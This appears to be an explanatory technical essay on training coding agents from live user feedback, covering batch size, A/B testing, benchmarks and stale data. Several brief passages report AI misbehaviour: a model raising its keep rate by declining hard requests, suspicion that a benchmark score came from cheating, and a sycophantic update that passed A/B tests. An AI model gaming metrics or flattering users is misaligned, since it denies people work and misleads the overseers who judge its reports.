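In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report one of the most detailed sweeps of batch size in RL on language models. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems using GRPO, with eight responses to each problem. With batches of 1,024 to 8,192 responses, the model needed about 123,000 responses in total to reach 77% accuracy on competition problems, so the number of updates fell from 120 to 15 as the batches grew. With batches of 16,384, it needed 197,000 responses, 60% more, and the number of updates fell only to 12.

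The gradient lengths are consistent with this. For batches of up to 8,192 responses, they shrank almost in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size, as expected when the gradient is mostly noise. Between 16,384 and 32,768 responses, the median length fell to 0.82 of its earlier value, whereas pure noise would have reduced it to 0.71. Putting this ratio into the two-batch calculation gives a noise scale of roughly 30,000 responses. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two runs used different step sizes and followed different paths.

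Li and colleagues increased the step size in proportion to the square root of the batch size. This is a common rule for Adam, the algorithm they used to turn gradients into weight changes. When they doubled the batch and left the step size unchanged, the model needed 67% more responses. A developer who enlarges a live batch without adjusting the step size could use data less efficiently and wrongly blame the batch size.

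Other studies also favour batches in the thousands. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that small batches performed better early in training but ended with lower performance, and used 2,048 problems per batch for its longest mathematics run. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), raising the batch from 128 to 1,024 lifted recall at 90% precision from 0.18 to 0.81 on one detection task. Batch size may not explain all of that gain, because after the same number of updates a run with larger batches has also seen more data.

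Longer tasks are noisier. *VL Norm* (2025) sampled 128 responses to a mathematics question and found that the squared deviation of a response's gradient from the mean grew about linearly with the response's length. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise scale in two simulated control tasks, with one reward at the end of each attempt. As attempts lengthened from 5 actions to 200, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533 for balancing a pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for a running robot.

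None of these measurements comes from live users. Automatic graders for mathematics give the same answer the same score every time, and GRPO removes much of the variation in difficulty between problems. A live loop has neither advantage, so its noise scale is probably larger for tasks of similar length. Composer's batches contain billions of tokens but far fewer rewards. If a rollout averaged 100,000 tokens, 2 billion tokens would contain only 20,000 rollouts, each with one outcome to judge.

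### Waiting for traffic

In simulated training, a developer who wants a larger batch can rent more computers. A live product has a fixed number of users, so a larger batch takes longer to collect. A strictly on-policy loop also needs a new deployment for every update, so the developer can't split a large batch into several small updates.

The formula for the improvement per update gives a rough guide to the best compromise. Let n be the number of usable interactions per hour, and let h be the hours needed to train, test and deploy a checkpoint. Interactions that arrive during those hours come too late for the current update, and by the next one they are off-policy. One cycle then lasts h + B/n hours and achieves a fraction B/(B + N) of the largest possible improvement. Dividing the second quantity by the first and setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives

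B_best = √( N × h × n )

The best batch size is the geometric mean of the noise scale and the number of interactions that arrive during the overhead. The table below compares the options for a noise scale of 10,000, 100,000 usable interactions an hour and one hour of overhead. The last column is in units of the largest possible improvement from one update.

| Batch size | Length of cycle | Improvement per update | Improvement per hour |
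|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.01 hours | 9% | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 hours | 50% | 0.45 |
| 31,600 | 1.3 hours | 76% | 0.58 |
| 100,000 | 2 hours | 91% | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 hours | 99% | 0.09 |

Learning is equally slow with the smallest batches (1,000) and the largest (a million), because the smallest waste deployments on unreliable updates and the largest waste traffic on precision that hardly improves each update. If deployment took no time, the best batch size under the formula would be as small as possible, since each new policy could build on the last improvement immediately. Live loops therefore use large batches partly because deployment is slow. Cutting the deployment overhead to a quarter halves the best batch size.

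The calculation assumes steady traffic, a well-tuned step and a noise scale that is constant across updates. Real traffic changes while the batch fills. An eleven-hour batch might begin with programmers in Europe and end with programmers in California, and its gradient would average the two groups. By the time the new checkpoint is in service, the users may again be mostly European. The longer the batch takes to fill, the more people will also have moved on to different projects since its first interactions. A batch covering exactly one day would average out the daily cycle, but it would allow only one update a day and still miss the difference between weekdays and weekends.

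As training continues, the remaining advantages shrink and the noise scale rises. In the example, if the noise scale rises tenfold to 100,000, the best batch size also rises to 100,000, and the improvement per hour falls from 0.58 to 0.25 of the largest possible improvement. That maximum is also smaller late in training. Live training with fixed traffic can therefore slow sharply long before it reaches the best policy.

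### Learning more from each interaction

A developer who cannot get more users can reduce the variance of each interaction's gradient. The simplest way is to subtract a baseline, the expected reward for the situation, from the reward received.

Tab shows when a baseline helps. Suppose the developer adds 1 to every reward, so that acceptance earns 1.75, rejection 0.75 and silence 1. The ranking of actions stays the same, but at an acceptance chance of 35% the noise scale rises from 46.5 to 486.5 because every action now earns a large positive reward. The best baseline removes that offset and lowers the noise scale to 45.5. With Tab's original reward, the best baseline lowers the noise scale by only one interaction, because the average reward in that situation is already close to zero. Almost all the remaining noise comes from users' unpredictable decisions, which no baseline can remove. Composer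 is likely to gain more, because an agent's tasks vary widely in difficulty and some of that variation is visible in the request.

For live requests, the baseline has to come from other requests or from a prediction. *BASIS* (2026) builds one from the rewards of other prompts in the same batch. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) predicts the reward from the policy's internal activations, which takes little extra compute because the model already produces them. It also compares one attempt at each of many prompts with eight attempts at each of an eighth as many prompts, using equally good baselines for both. The repeated attempts gave a noisier gradient, so the variety of live requests is an advantage once a usable baseline exists. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) similarly advises that more problems per batch may be better when the developer cannot train on the same problems repeatedly.

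A learned value model, or critic, goes further by predicting the final reward from each intermediate step. Training can then credit a step for how much it changed the prediction, without waiting for the rest of the rollout to reveal whether the task succeeded. This reduces noise, but errors in the critic's predictions enter the gradient as bias. Wei and colleagues describe the balance by the expected cosine between the batch gradient and the true one, which is 1 when they point the same way:

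expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + N/B)

Here c is the cosine between the estimator's average gradient and the true gradient, and N is the estimator's noise scale. Suppose a critic gives c = 0.9 and N = 500, while training without one gives c = 1 and N = 2,000. With a batch of 100, the cosine between the batch's gradient estimate and the true gradient is 0.37 with the critic and 0.22 without it. With a batch of 10,000, it is 0.88 with the critic and 0.91 without it. The critic's advantage disappears at a batch size of about 5,900, because above that size its bias lowers the cosine more than its reduced noise raises it.

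Wei and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a model with 4 billion parameters to complete tasks in a computer terminal. With batches of 128 and 512 rollouts, the critic-based versions led by up to 5.9 percentage points. With batches of 2,048, all the methods scored within 0.6 points of each other, and the version without a critic used 18–29% less computing time. A critic with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512, using about a quarter of the computation. They ran each setting once, so the exact figures are uncertain. Their critics also had access to each task's grading tests and target state, which live requests don't include.

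Crediting each turn separately should help most when few turns matter. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) added routine turns to a simulated task and compared separate credit with giving every turn the final reward. With a perfect critic, separate credit raised the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio 2.3-fold when every turn was a real decision and 17-fold when only one in 51 was. A real critic would make mistakes, especially on the unusual decisions that matter most, so the 17-fold gain is closer to an upper limit.

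Composer 2.5's textual hints assign credit without predicting a reward. Cursor gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, receives an error, and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely affects the final reward. To correct it, the training system inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the bad call. As in OpenClaw-RL, training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint, but here only for that turn. The rest of the rollout adds no noise to this correction, although the model still trains on the final reward.

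Hints require additional computation, and a person or system must find the mistake and write a suitable correction. They also replace the user's judgement with the hint writer's. A hint to shorten explanations will reliably shorten them, whether or not users want that. Some versions of the technique also become noisier as training succeeds. *OPRD* (2026) proves that when training estimates the difference between the two sets of probabilities from sampled tokens, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero as the model approaches its target.

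### Systematic error in a large batch

Averaging does not remove systematic error, so if the measured reward points away from the intended goal, a larger batch only makes the wrong update more certain. In Wei and colleagues' formula, the cosine cannot exceed c, however large B is. They apply the formula to bias from a critic, but the same limit holds if G is the gradient of the intended goal and the bias comes from the reward.

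Suppose programmers accept 27% of some type of suggestion but soon delete nearly a fifth of the code they accept, so only 22% of the suggestions are useful. If the model's developer wants to count the deleted ones as rejections, showing the suggestion loses 0.03 on average, and the model should not show it. But the measured reward counts them as acceptances, so showing the suggestion appears to gain 0.02 on average. A batch of 100 interactions pushes the policy towards showing the bad suggestion about 62% of the time, and a batch of 100,000 does so almost every time.

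## How to tell whether a new checkpoint is better

A live product's users, their projects and the time of day all change between checkpoints, so the measured reward can rise even if the model hasn't improved. To check, developers run an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old version (A) or the new one (B) over the same period and compare the groups' averages. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance differences, so a gap too large to be explained by chance must come from the new version.

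### The size of a test

If each group has n observations, each with variance σ², the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when the versions are equally good.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For 80% power, the true difference δ must equal 2.80 standard errors. The first 1.96 reach the threshold, and the other 0.84 allow for bad luck, since the observed difference falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one only 20% of the time. Solving for n gives

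n = 2 × 2.80² × σ² / δ² ≈ 16σ² / δ²

In *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) describe this as a rule of thumb widely used in academia and industry. Halving the planned effect quadruples the required sample. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the smallest observed difference that counts as significant is about 0.7 of the planned effect (1.96/2.80). When no earlier results suggest what effect to plan for, *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) recommends planning for the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

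### Composer 1.5's results

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5 in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that persist in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, and it gives no sample sizes, confidence intervals or baselines. It also does not say how long an edit had to last or how many updates separated the two versions.

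Without a baseline, nobody outside Cursor can work out how much data the test needed. Suppose 80% of edits persisted under the old version, and read the gain as relative, so that the rate rose by 1.82 percentage points to 81.8%. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the rule gives

n = 16 × 0.16 / 0.01824² ≈ 7,700 independent edits per group

Detecting the same relative gain would take about 31,000 edits per group if the baseline were 50%, and about 1,600 if it were 95%. Complaints are probably rarer than persisting edits, so a relative change in their rate is harder to detect. If 10% of conversations contained a dissatisfied follow-up, detecting a relative fall of 3.13% would take about 147,000 conversations per group.

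Cursor has enough traffic to collect samples of this size quickly, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain in persistence unless the test was short. It is harder to judge whether Cursor picked this result from several tests. The three measures are also not independent evidence of better code, since users may complain less just because they wait less.

### Judging one update at a time

Suppose that Composer's gain came from twenty updates of equal value. Each would have raised persistence by 0.09 percentage points, a twentieth of the total, and detecting one would take 400 times as much data. The sample needed falls quickly as the versions being compared lie further apart:

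| Updates between the two versions | Difference in persistence | Edits needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 points | 3,100,000 |
| 5 | 0.46 points | 123,000 |
| 10 | 0.91 points | 31,000 |
| 20 | 1.82 points | 7,700 |

If a five-hour cycle supplies 20,000 rollouts, as estimated earlier, and each rollout yields one edit, testing a single update would take about 300 cycles, or nine weeks. By then, the loop would have produced about 300 newer versions.

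A smaller test of a single update is close to useless. With 7,700 edits per group, the better checkpoint would show the lower persistence rate 44% of the time. The test would reach significance only about 5% of the time, and a third of those results would favour the worse checkpoint. Any significant gain would also exaggerate the improvement, because the observed difference must exceed about 1.3 points to be significant, which is about 14 times the true difference.

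Training can make progress even when nobody can verify the individual updates, because their random errors partly cancel while the improvements add up. A developer can therefore measure the accumulated change by keeping an older checkpoint in service for a fixed group of users and comparing every later version with it.

This group can be small. If 5% of traffic goes to the old checkpoint and the rest to the current one, the test in the last row of the table needs about 4,000 edits from the old version and 77,000 from the new. This takes more data in total than an even split, but most of it comes from users who would have had the new version anyway. The 5% get an older model, and their reactions are off-policy data for the next update. The comparison also measures only the combined effect of the updates, so a harmful one can go unnoticed among several good ones.

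Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed reference also reveals slow decline. Cursor deploys a checkpoint if its tests show no significant regression, but a test too small to detect a gain of 0.09 points will also miss a loss of the same size. Twenty such losses in a row would add up to 1.8 points, even though every checkpoint had passed its comparison with the previous one.

### Many edits from one user

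The sample sizes so far assume independent edits, but one careful programmer may rewrite most of what an agent produces while another keeps nearly everything. If each user supplies m edits and a share ρ of the variance comes from differences between users, the required number of edits grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.1, roughly the figure for experienced Copilot users' decisions to accept suggestions, and each user makes 50 edits, the factor is 5.9. Detecting Composer's full gain then takes about 45,000 edits per group, from 910 users. Even with unlimited edits from each user, the test would need at least 770 users per group. To detect the gain from one of the twenty steps, that minimum rises to about 308,000.

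Zhou and colleagues give an example in which users average 4.2 sessions each. A calculation that treats the sessions as independent requires 1,440 sessions per group, while one that allows for repeated sessions from the same user requires 3,986. In their simulations, tests planned as if sessions were independent produced false positives 11% of the time with about five sessions per user and 26% with about twenty, instead of the intended 5%. In one of their real experiments, the correct calculation increased the planned duration from one week to four.

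Edits to the same codebase are also related, since a programmer who abandons a feature may delete hundreds of lines at once. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines of human and agent code in 215 open-source repositories in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. They ran 22 analyses across repositories comparing human code with code from Devin, an autonomous coding agent. When they treated lines as independent, 15 analyses showed that Devin's code was modified sooner. When they allowed for the similarity of lines within a repository, only 3 did, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

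Another option is to randomise conversations instead of users. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues did this with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025). The same person could then use both versions, so differences between users largely cancel out. But experience with one version can change how a person reacts to the other. For example, if one version breaks someone's code in the morning, they may check every edit in the afternoon, whichever version wrote it.

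### Errors that frequent releases invite

A developer who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they are significant is more likely to get a false positive, because each check can produce one by chance. If the two checkpoints are equally good and the developer checks after every tenth of the planned data, the probability of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%. Stopping rules designed for repeated checks can keep it at 5%.

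Testing many checkpoints causes the same problem. If twenty new checkpoints are no better than the old one, the chance that at least one shows a significant gain is 40%. If the developer picks the checkpoint with the highest score, that score will also tend to overstate its quality. Suppose all twenty have a true persistence rate of 80% and the developer measures each on 7,700 edits. The standard error of each measurement is 0.46 percentage points, and the highest of the twenty scores will be 0.85 points too high on average. That is nearly half of Composer's assumed gain.

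If the checkpoints do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. The expected share is

τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the checkpoints' true rates and s is the standard error of each measurement. With τ = 0.1 points and s = 0.46, the share is about 5%. The developer can get an honest figure by testing the winner again on new data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also advises writing down the threshold for success before the results arrive, so that the observed difference cannot influence what counts as a win.

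Users may also react to the change itself. A new checkpoint that explains its work differently might get more attention for a few days, or annoy people used to the old style. When versions last five hours, a test of one version measures only first impressions. A long-running comparison can show whether the difference persists after users have had a week or two to adjust. The developer can also compare the checkpoints on new users, who have no habits from the old version.

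The mix of users changes as well. If both versions receive constant shares of the traffic, these changes affect both groups equally. But increasing the new version's share during the test can bias the comparison. Suppose the two versions are identical, and 78% of edits persist on Friday and 84% on Saturday. On Friday the new version handles 10,000 of 100,000 edits, and on Saturday it handles 20,000 of 40,000. Over both days, its persistence rate is 82.0%, against 79.1% for the old version. It appears 2.9 points better only because a larger share of its edits came from Saturday. Comparing the versions within each day and then averaging the differences removes this error.

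Users who dislike a new version may switch to another model, which can distort the test because the new version's average then covers only the people who stayed. Analysts therefore need to track everyone they assigned to a version, including those who stop using it.

### Getting more from the same users

A developer can reduce the noise from differences between users by taking their earlier behaviour into account, a method known as CUPED. Let Y be the share of a user's edits that persist during the test, X the same user's share before it, and X̄ the average of X over all users. The test then compares

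Y − β(X − X̄)

where β is the slope that best predicts Y from X. A person who has always kept nearly everything no longer makes one version look good by landing in its group. Random assignment gives both groups the same expected X, so the adjustment does not favour either version. The variance falls to 1 − r² of its original value, where r is the correlation between X and Y.

In the example with 50 edits per user, if people's habits are stable and the developer also has 50 earlier edits from each user, the correlation is about 0.85 and the number of users needed per group falls from 910 to about 260. The method cannot help with new users, who have no history. X must also be measured before the test, since the new version may affect behaviour during it.

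Explicit ratings are a more direct measure of satisfaction than persistence, but few people give them. Chen and colleagues asked OpenHands users for a rating of one to five stars each time the agent stopped working, and about 5% responded. To use the other sessions too, they developed a method called PULSE. They trained a model to predict ratings from 15 features of a session, including the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent pushed code to the shared repository. For each version, the average rating is then estimated as

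mean rating + λ × (mean prediction for unrated sessions − mean prediction for rated sessions)

The bracket corrects for luck in which sessions received ratings. If the rated sessions happened to be unusually successful, the predictions for them are higher than those for the unrated sessions, and the bracket lowers the estimate. The weight λ depends on how closely the predictions follow the ratings.

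Across more than 36,000 sessions and 15,000 users, PULSE narrowed confidence intervals by an average of 39.5% compared with ratings alone. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet against Claude Sonnet 4, the interval for the difference in satisfaction shrank from [−3.95%, 11.78%] to [1.99%, 8.06%], which excludes zero. Each test still took two to three weeks, even though the largest differences, those between whole models, were 6–8%.

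The reported improvement is larger than the prediction model's accuracy would suggest, since its predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with users' ratings. At that correlation, with about twenty unrated sessions for every rated one, the formula would narrow an interval by about 4%. A 40% reduction would need a correlation of around 0.8. Chen and colleagues attribute the variation between tests to how well the model explains each test's sample. If some of those ratings were in the model's training data, the model would fit them too closely and the intervals would be too narrow. PULSE also assumes that users who give ratings resemble those who don't. If only delighted or furious users respond, the correction learned from them may be wrong for everyone else.

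### Keep rate and dissatisfied follow-ups

Even a large, well-run A/B test compares only the quantities it measures, and OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o had done well in its A/B tests. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes two measures that Cursor uses to test the software around its models. One is the keep rate, the fraction of the agent's proposed code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. The keep rate falls when users rewrite the code or ask the agent to fix it.

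Code can survive for reasons unrelated to its quality. The user may not have found the bug yet, or may have abandoned the project. Users may also delete good code because they changed their mind about the feature. Waiting longer to check whether code survived reveals more faults but delays the result, and a loop that updates every five hours can't use a reward that takes a week to measure.

The keep rate also depends on whether the developer counts lines or tasks. Suppose an agent completes one task with 1,000 lines that all stay and nine tasks with 10 lines each that the user deletes. The keep rate is 92% by line but 10% by task. Weighting affects results from open-source data too. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that agents' lines were 17% less likely than human lines to be modified at any given moment when every pull request (a package of proposed changes) had equal weight. Rahman and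 colleagues found no difference when every line had equal weight.

A model can raise its keep rate by attempting fewer hard requests. Suppose version A edits code for all 100 requests it receives, and users keep 80 of the edits. Version B declines the 20 hardest requests, and users keep 68 of its 80 edits. The keep rate rises from 80% to 85%, but users keep 12 fewer edits. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it makes the users comparable but each version still chooses which requests to attempt. Counting kept edits per request would show this drop.

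For the other measure, a language model reads the user's reply to the agent's first output and judges whether the user was satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature probably got what they wanted, while one who pastes in an error report probably didn't. This can reveal problems that the keep rate misses, such as a correct change with a confusing explanation. But it leaves out users who give up without replying, and the language model can misread replies.

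Missed complaints make a test less sensitive. Suppose 10% of conversations contained a complaint and Cursor's reader detected only 35.9% of them, GPT-4o-mini's rate for feedback in Liu and colleagues' chat logs. Detecting a relative fall of 3.13% in complaints would then take about 440,000 conversations per group, instead of the 147,000 needed if the reader detected every complaint. More data would make up for the missed complaints only if the reader missed the same share in both groups. A friendlier checkpoint might lead users to complain more politely, and the reader might then miss more of their complaints.

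Cursor watches several such measures and looks for consistent movement across them (Jain, 2026, *How we compare model quality in Cursor*). Agreement is reassuring when the measures have different weaknesses, but less so when one change in behaviour could move them all. For example, a model that takes on only easy edits finishes faster, has more of its code kept and receives fewer complaints.

### CursorBench

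Cursor runs a benchmark called CursorBench before it deploys a new checkpoint. To build the benchmark, Cursor traces code that its engineers committed back to the request that led an agent to write it. The request becomes the task, and the committed code is the reference solution. AI graders score the results. The requests are short and often vague. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about Cursor's use of Claude, describes one that consists of an error report and the word "fix". Another gives the wrong part of the program as the cause, to test whether the model will question the user.

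The tasks are also larger than those in public benchmarks. In Cursor's comparison, the median task required changes to 181 lines, against 7–10 lines in two versions of SWE-bench, a public set of software problems. On the version of CursorBench that Cursor used in March 2026, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. A 17-point difference between generations is easy to see, but two successive live checkpoints may differ by a small fraction of a point.

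Cursor runs the tasks several times and pools the results to reduce noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes another evaluation in which sampling more answers per question lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. On the CursorBench 4.1 leaderboard, three models score between 61.3% and 61.5%, and Cursor warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful. Cursor also replaces tasks as agents improve, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Anthropic reports a score of 72.9% for Claude Fable 5, which is higher than any score on the 4.1 leaderboard.

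A high score can also come from cheating. Fable 5 did so well that Cursor's evaluation team became suspicious and read records of its reasoning on the hardest tasks before accepting the result. Outsiders have few ways to check such scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes CursorBench results but takes them from Cursor's own leaderboard.

Cursor's engineers may not do the same kind of work as a student or a data analyst. A grader may also approve code that a developer finds unpleasant to work with. Cursor therefore tests behaviour separately, including whether the model edits code when the user only asked a question and how it handles interruptions. Even so, Cursor wrote when it introduced Composer 2.5 that existing benchmarks do not capture communication style well.

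Jain reports that CursorBench's model rankings match Cursor's live measures more closely than those of public benchmarks do. But that evidence comes from comparing different models, often with large gaps between them. A benchmark can rank such models correctly and still fail to detect a small change in how one model behaves towards users between checkpoints.

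## How old data pushes a behaviour too far

A gradient gives the direction of improvement for the policy that produced the data. If the developer keeps updating the weights from that data, the policy changes but the direction stays the same, and the measured reward can start to fall. This can happen even when the reward matches what users want.

### The clarifying-question example

Suppose the measured reward depends only on x, the share of turns in which a coding agent asks a clarifying question:

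J(x) = −(x − 0.2)²

The reward is highest when the agent asks a question in 20% of turns. If it asks less often, it misunderstands some requests, and if it asks more often, it annoys people. The gradient of the reward is −2(x − 0.2), where x is the fraction of turns in which the agent asks a question. The agent starts at x = 0.1, and each update adds 0.3 times the gradient to x.

The gradient at the start is 0.2, so the first update raises x by 0.06. If the developer then deploys the new policy and collects fresh data, the new gradient is 0.08 and the second update adds only 0.024. If the developer instead reuses the first gradient, every update adds another 0.06.

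| Updates | x, fresh data | Reward | x, first gradient reused | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | −0.0100 | 0.100 | −0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.160 | −0.0016 | 0.160 | −0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.184 | −0.0003 | 0.220 | −0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.194 | −0.00004 | 0.280 | −0.0064 |
| 4 | 0.197 | −0.00001 | 0.340 | −0.0196 |

After two updates, the reused gradient has done almost as well as fresh data. After four, the agent asks a question in 34% of turns and the reward is lower than at the start. Noise plays no part in this, since the first gradient was exact. (Composer did once drift towards asking too many questions, but Jackson and colleagues blame a quirk in its reward function, not old data.)

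Four steps of size 0.3 along the same gradient equal one step of size 1.2. With a step size of 0.075, the four reused steps would have moved x only to 0.16, which is safe but no better than one fresh update with a step size of 0.3.

The same reasoning shows how far a policy can safely move before it needs new data. If G is the gradient where the data were collected and the curvature of the reward is never more than L, a move of size Δ along the gradient changes the reward by at least

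GΔ − ½LΔ²

This is positive only when Δ is less than 2G/L, so improvement is guaranteed only near the policy that collected the data. In the example, G is 0.2 and L is 2, so the safe range is 0.2. At x = 0.19, the gradient and the safe range are both 0.02. Plain gradient steps shrink with the gradient, but Adam rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so they shrink much less. Old data that was harmless early in training can therefore cause overshoot later.

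### Data that arrive late

Staleness is the number of updates between the policy that produced the data and the policy being updated. Reusing a batch makes it stale, but a batch can also be stale on first use. In asynchronous RL, some machines generate rollouts while others update the weights, so neither group has to wait for the other. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao et al., 2025) describes a large system of this kind. Data can age while the model writes a long response and while the finished response waits to be used for training. In a live product, it also ages while users take time to react.

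Late data can make a behaviour swing back and forth. In the clarifying-question example, if each update uses the gradient from one update earlier, the share of turns with a question rises to 24% and then settles at 20%. With gradients from three updates earlier, the share reaches 36% after five updates and falls to zero by the eleventh. The swings would keep growing if the share could go below zero.

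Staleness is measured by the number of model updates since the data were collected. Week-old data from an unchanged model are therefore still on-policy, although the users may have moved on to other work. Cursor's five-hour cycle keeps data fresh because each cycle trains on reactions to the current checkpoint. Data collected over five hours would not stay fresh if the model were updated every ten minutes.

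### Importance weighting

A developer can partly correct for staleness by counting each old response more or less heavily, according to how likely the current policy is to produce it. The importance weight is

w = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Multiplying any quantity by w and averaging over the old policy's actions gives that quantity's average over the new policy's actions, because the old probabilities cancel. If Tab's old policy showed a suggestion 50% of the time in some situation and the new one shows it 80% of the time, each shown suggestion gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each time Tab showed nothing gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

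Uneven weights make the average noisier. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure this with the effective sample size,

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_B)² / (w₁² + … + w_B²)

which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. In the Tab example, 1,000 old requests are worth about 735 fresh ones. If the old policy had shown a suggestion only 5% of the time and the new one showed it half the time, the 50 shown suggestions would each have a weight of 10, and the 1,000 requests would be worth only 190.

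Language models make the problem worse because the weight of a whole response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation σ. If its distribution is normal, the effective share of a large batch of T-token responses is about

e^(−σ²T)

With σ = 0.01, the two policies differ by about 1% on a typical token. The effective share is 90% for responses of 1,000 tokens and 37% for responses of 10,000. For responses of 100,000 tokens, which a coding agent can easily produce, it is less than 0.01%, and a few rollouts dominate the update. Real token ratios are not independent, but their product still varies more between responses as the responses get longer.

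Huang and colleagues saw this happen while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with data up to ten updates old. They capped each response's weight at 8, which had delayed collapse the longest of the settings they tried, but the effective sample size still fell. The KL divergence between the generating and training policies then spiked, and training reward and test accuracy dropped sharply. To prevent this, they scale the step down in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size relative to its on-policy value, and subtract a baseline designed for weighted data. On a long task with tools, this let them use data two updates old and match the best accuracy of synchronous training in 42 hours instead of 105.

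Importance weighting also cannot supply reactions that the old data lack. People may welcome a clarifying question once in ten turns but lose patience if they get one every third turn. Data collected at the lower rate do not contain this impatience.

### Clipping

Many RL methods limit how far the policy can move on one set of data. The best-known limit comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and GRPO uses it too. Let A be the advantage, or how much better the response did than expected, and let r be the ratio of the new probability to the old one. For each token, training maximises

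min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. A common choice for ε is 0.2. If a response did well and the new policy already produces it 1.2 times as often as the old one, making it still more likely earns no further credit, and its gradient becomes zero. For a response that did badly, the gradient becomes zero once its probability falls below 0.8 times the old value.

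In the clarifying question example, clipping with small steps would stop x near 0.12 until the developer collected new data. The limits in the next three rounds would be about 0.144, 0.173 and 0.207. Reaching 20% would therefore take four rounds of data collection, but the overshoot would be under one percentage point. Training would be slower, and the gradient would have some bias because clipping removes part of the signal.

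In *Prosperity Before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Clipping affected 1.22% of tokens when the data was at least 256 updates old, compared with 0.05% when it was nearly fresh. In a smaller model, the clipped tokens tended to come from places where the model was uncertain what to write next, and included words such as "First", "Thus" and "verify", which open or redirect a step of reasoning. When they removed the clipping, the model at first learned much faster, sometimes as fast as with fresh data, but then collapsed.

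*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports the same early gain after widening the permitted range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5. It traces the later collapse to tokens in unsuccessful responses that the current policy already rarely produces. Training lowers the probability of these tokens further, and the most harmful updates come from the text after them. *Stale but Stable* (2026) argues against using a single range for all data, because a narrow range limits learning from most tokens and a wide one gives the oldest data too much influence. It therefore adjusts the range to how stale the data is.

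Clipping protects training only if the software compares the current model with the one that generated the responses. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics and copied the updated model to the machines generating responses only once every 96 updates. In all three runs, accuracy peaked at 73–74% and then fell below 30%. The software had taken the "old" probabilities from the current model at the start of each update. With one step per batch, the ratio of new to old probabilities was always exactly 1, so clipping never took effect. When Pan weighted the data using the probabilities recorded at generation, capping each weight at 2, accuracy ended at 76–79%. A live product that trains on old reactions therefore needs to record the probability of each response when serving it.

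### Rewarding luck again and again

Repeated training on a small batch also magnifies the effects of chance. Suppose programmers accept 20% of Tab's suggestions in some situation. Showing one then earns an average reward of −0.05, so the model should show nothing. If the current policy shows suggestions half the time, a batch of 20 requests might contain ten. There is a 32% chance that programmers accept three or more of those ten. Three acceptances and seven rejections earn an average of 0.05 per suggestion, so showing suggestions looks better than showing none.

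One update on this batch does little harm, because the next batch will probably push the policy the other way. But repeated passes over the same batch push the policy towards always making the suggestion. Once it always does, the importance-weighted reward on the batch has risen from 0.025 to 0.05 per request, while the average reward from new users has fallen from −0.025 to −0.05. The weights correct for the change in policy, but not for the luck behind the three acceptances.

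*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) tested three training algorithms on an 8-billion-parameter model, varying the number of updates per set of rollouts. When that number rose from 4 to 16, average accuracy after 1,600 updates fell for all three algorithms. Later updates on the same set use staler data, so the experiment does not separate the effect of luck from the effect of staleness.

Pan's experiments come closer to separating reuse from age. In a second training system, an error made the first 33 updates use the same 48 responses. With capped importance weights, the average reward over the last ten updates was close to zero in all four runs. The collapse came after update 50, well after the repetition had ended, so a check at the end of the repeated updates would have missed it. When Pan gave every update a new batch but kept the ages of the data the same, the reward reached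 0.70 in both runs. Repetition did not cause collapse with a method that ignores the old probabilities and gives less weight to tokens to which the current model assigns low probability. That method reached 0.73 or more whether or not the early batches were repeated.

### How much staleness training tolerates

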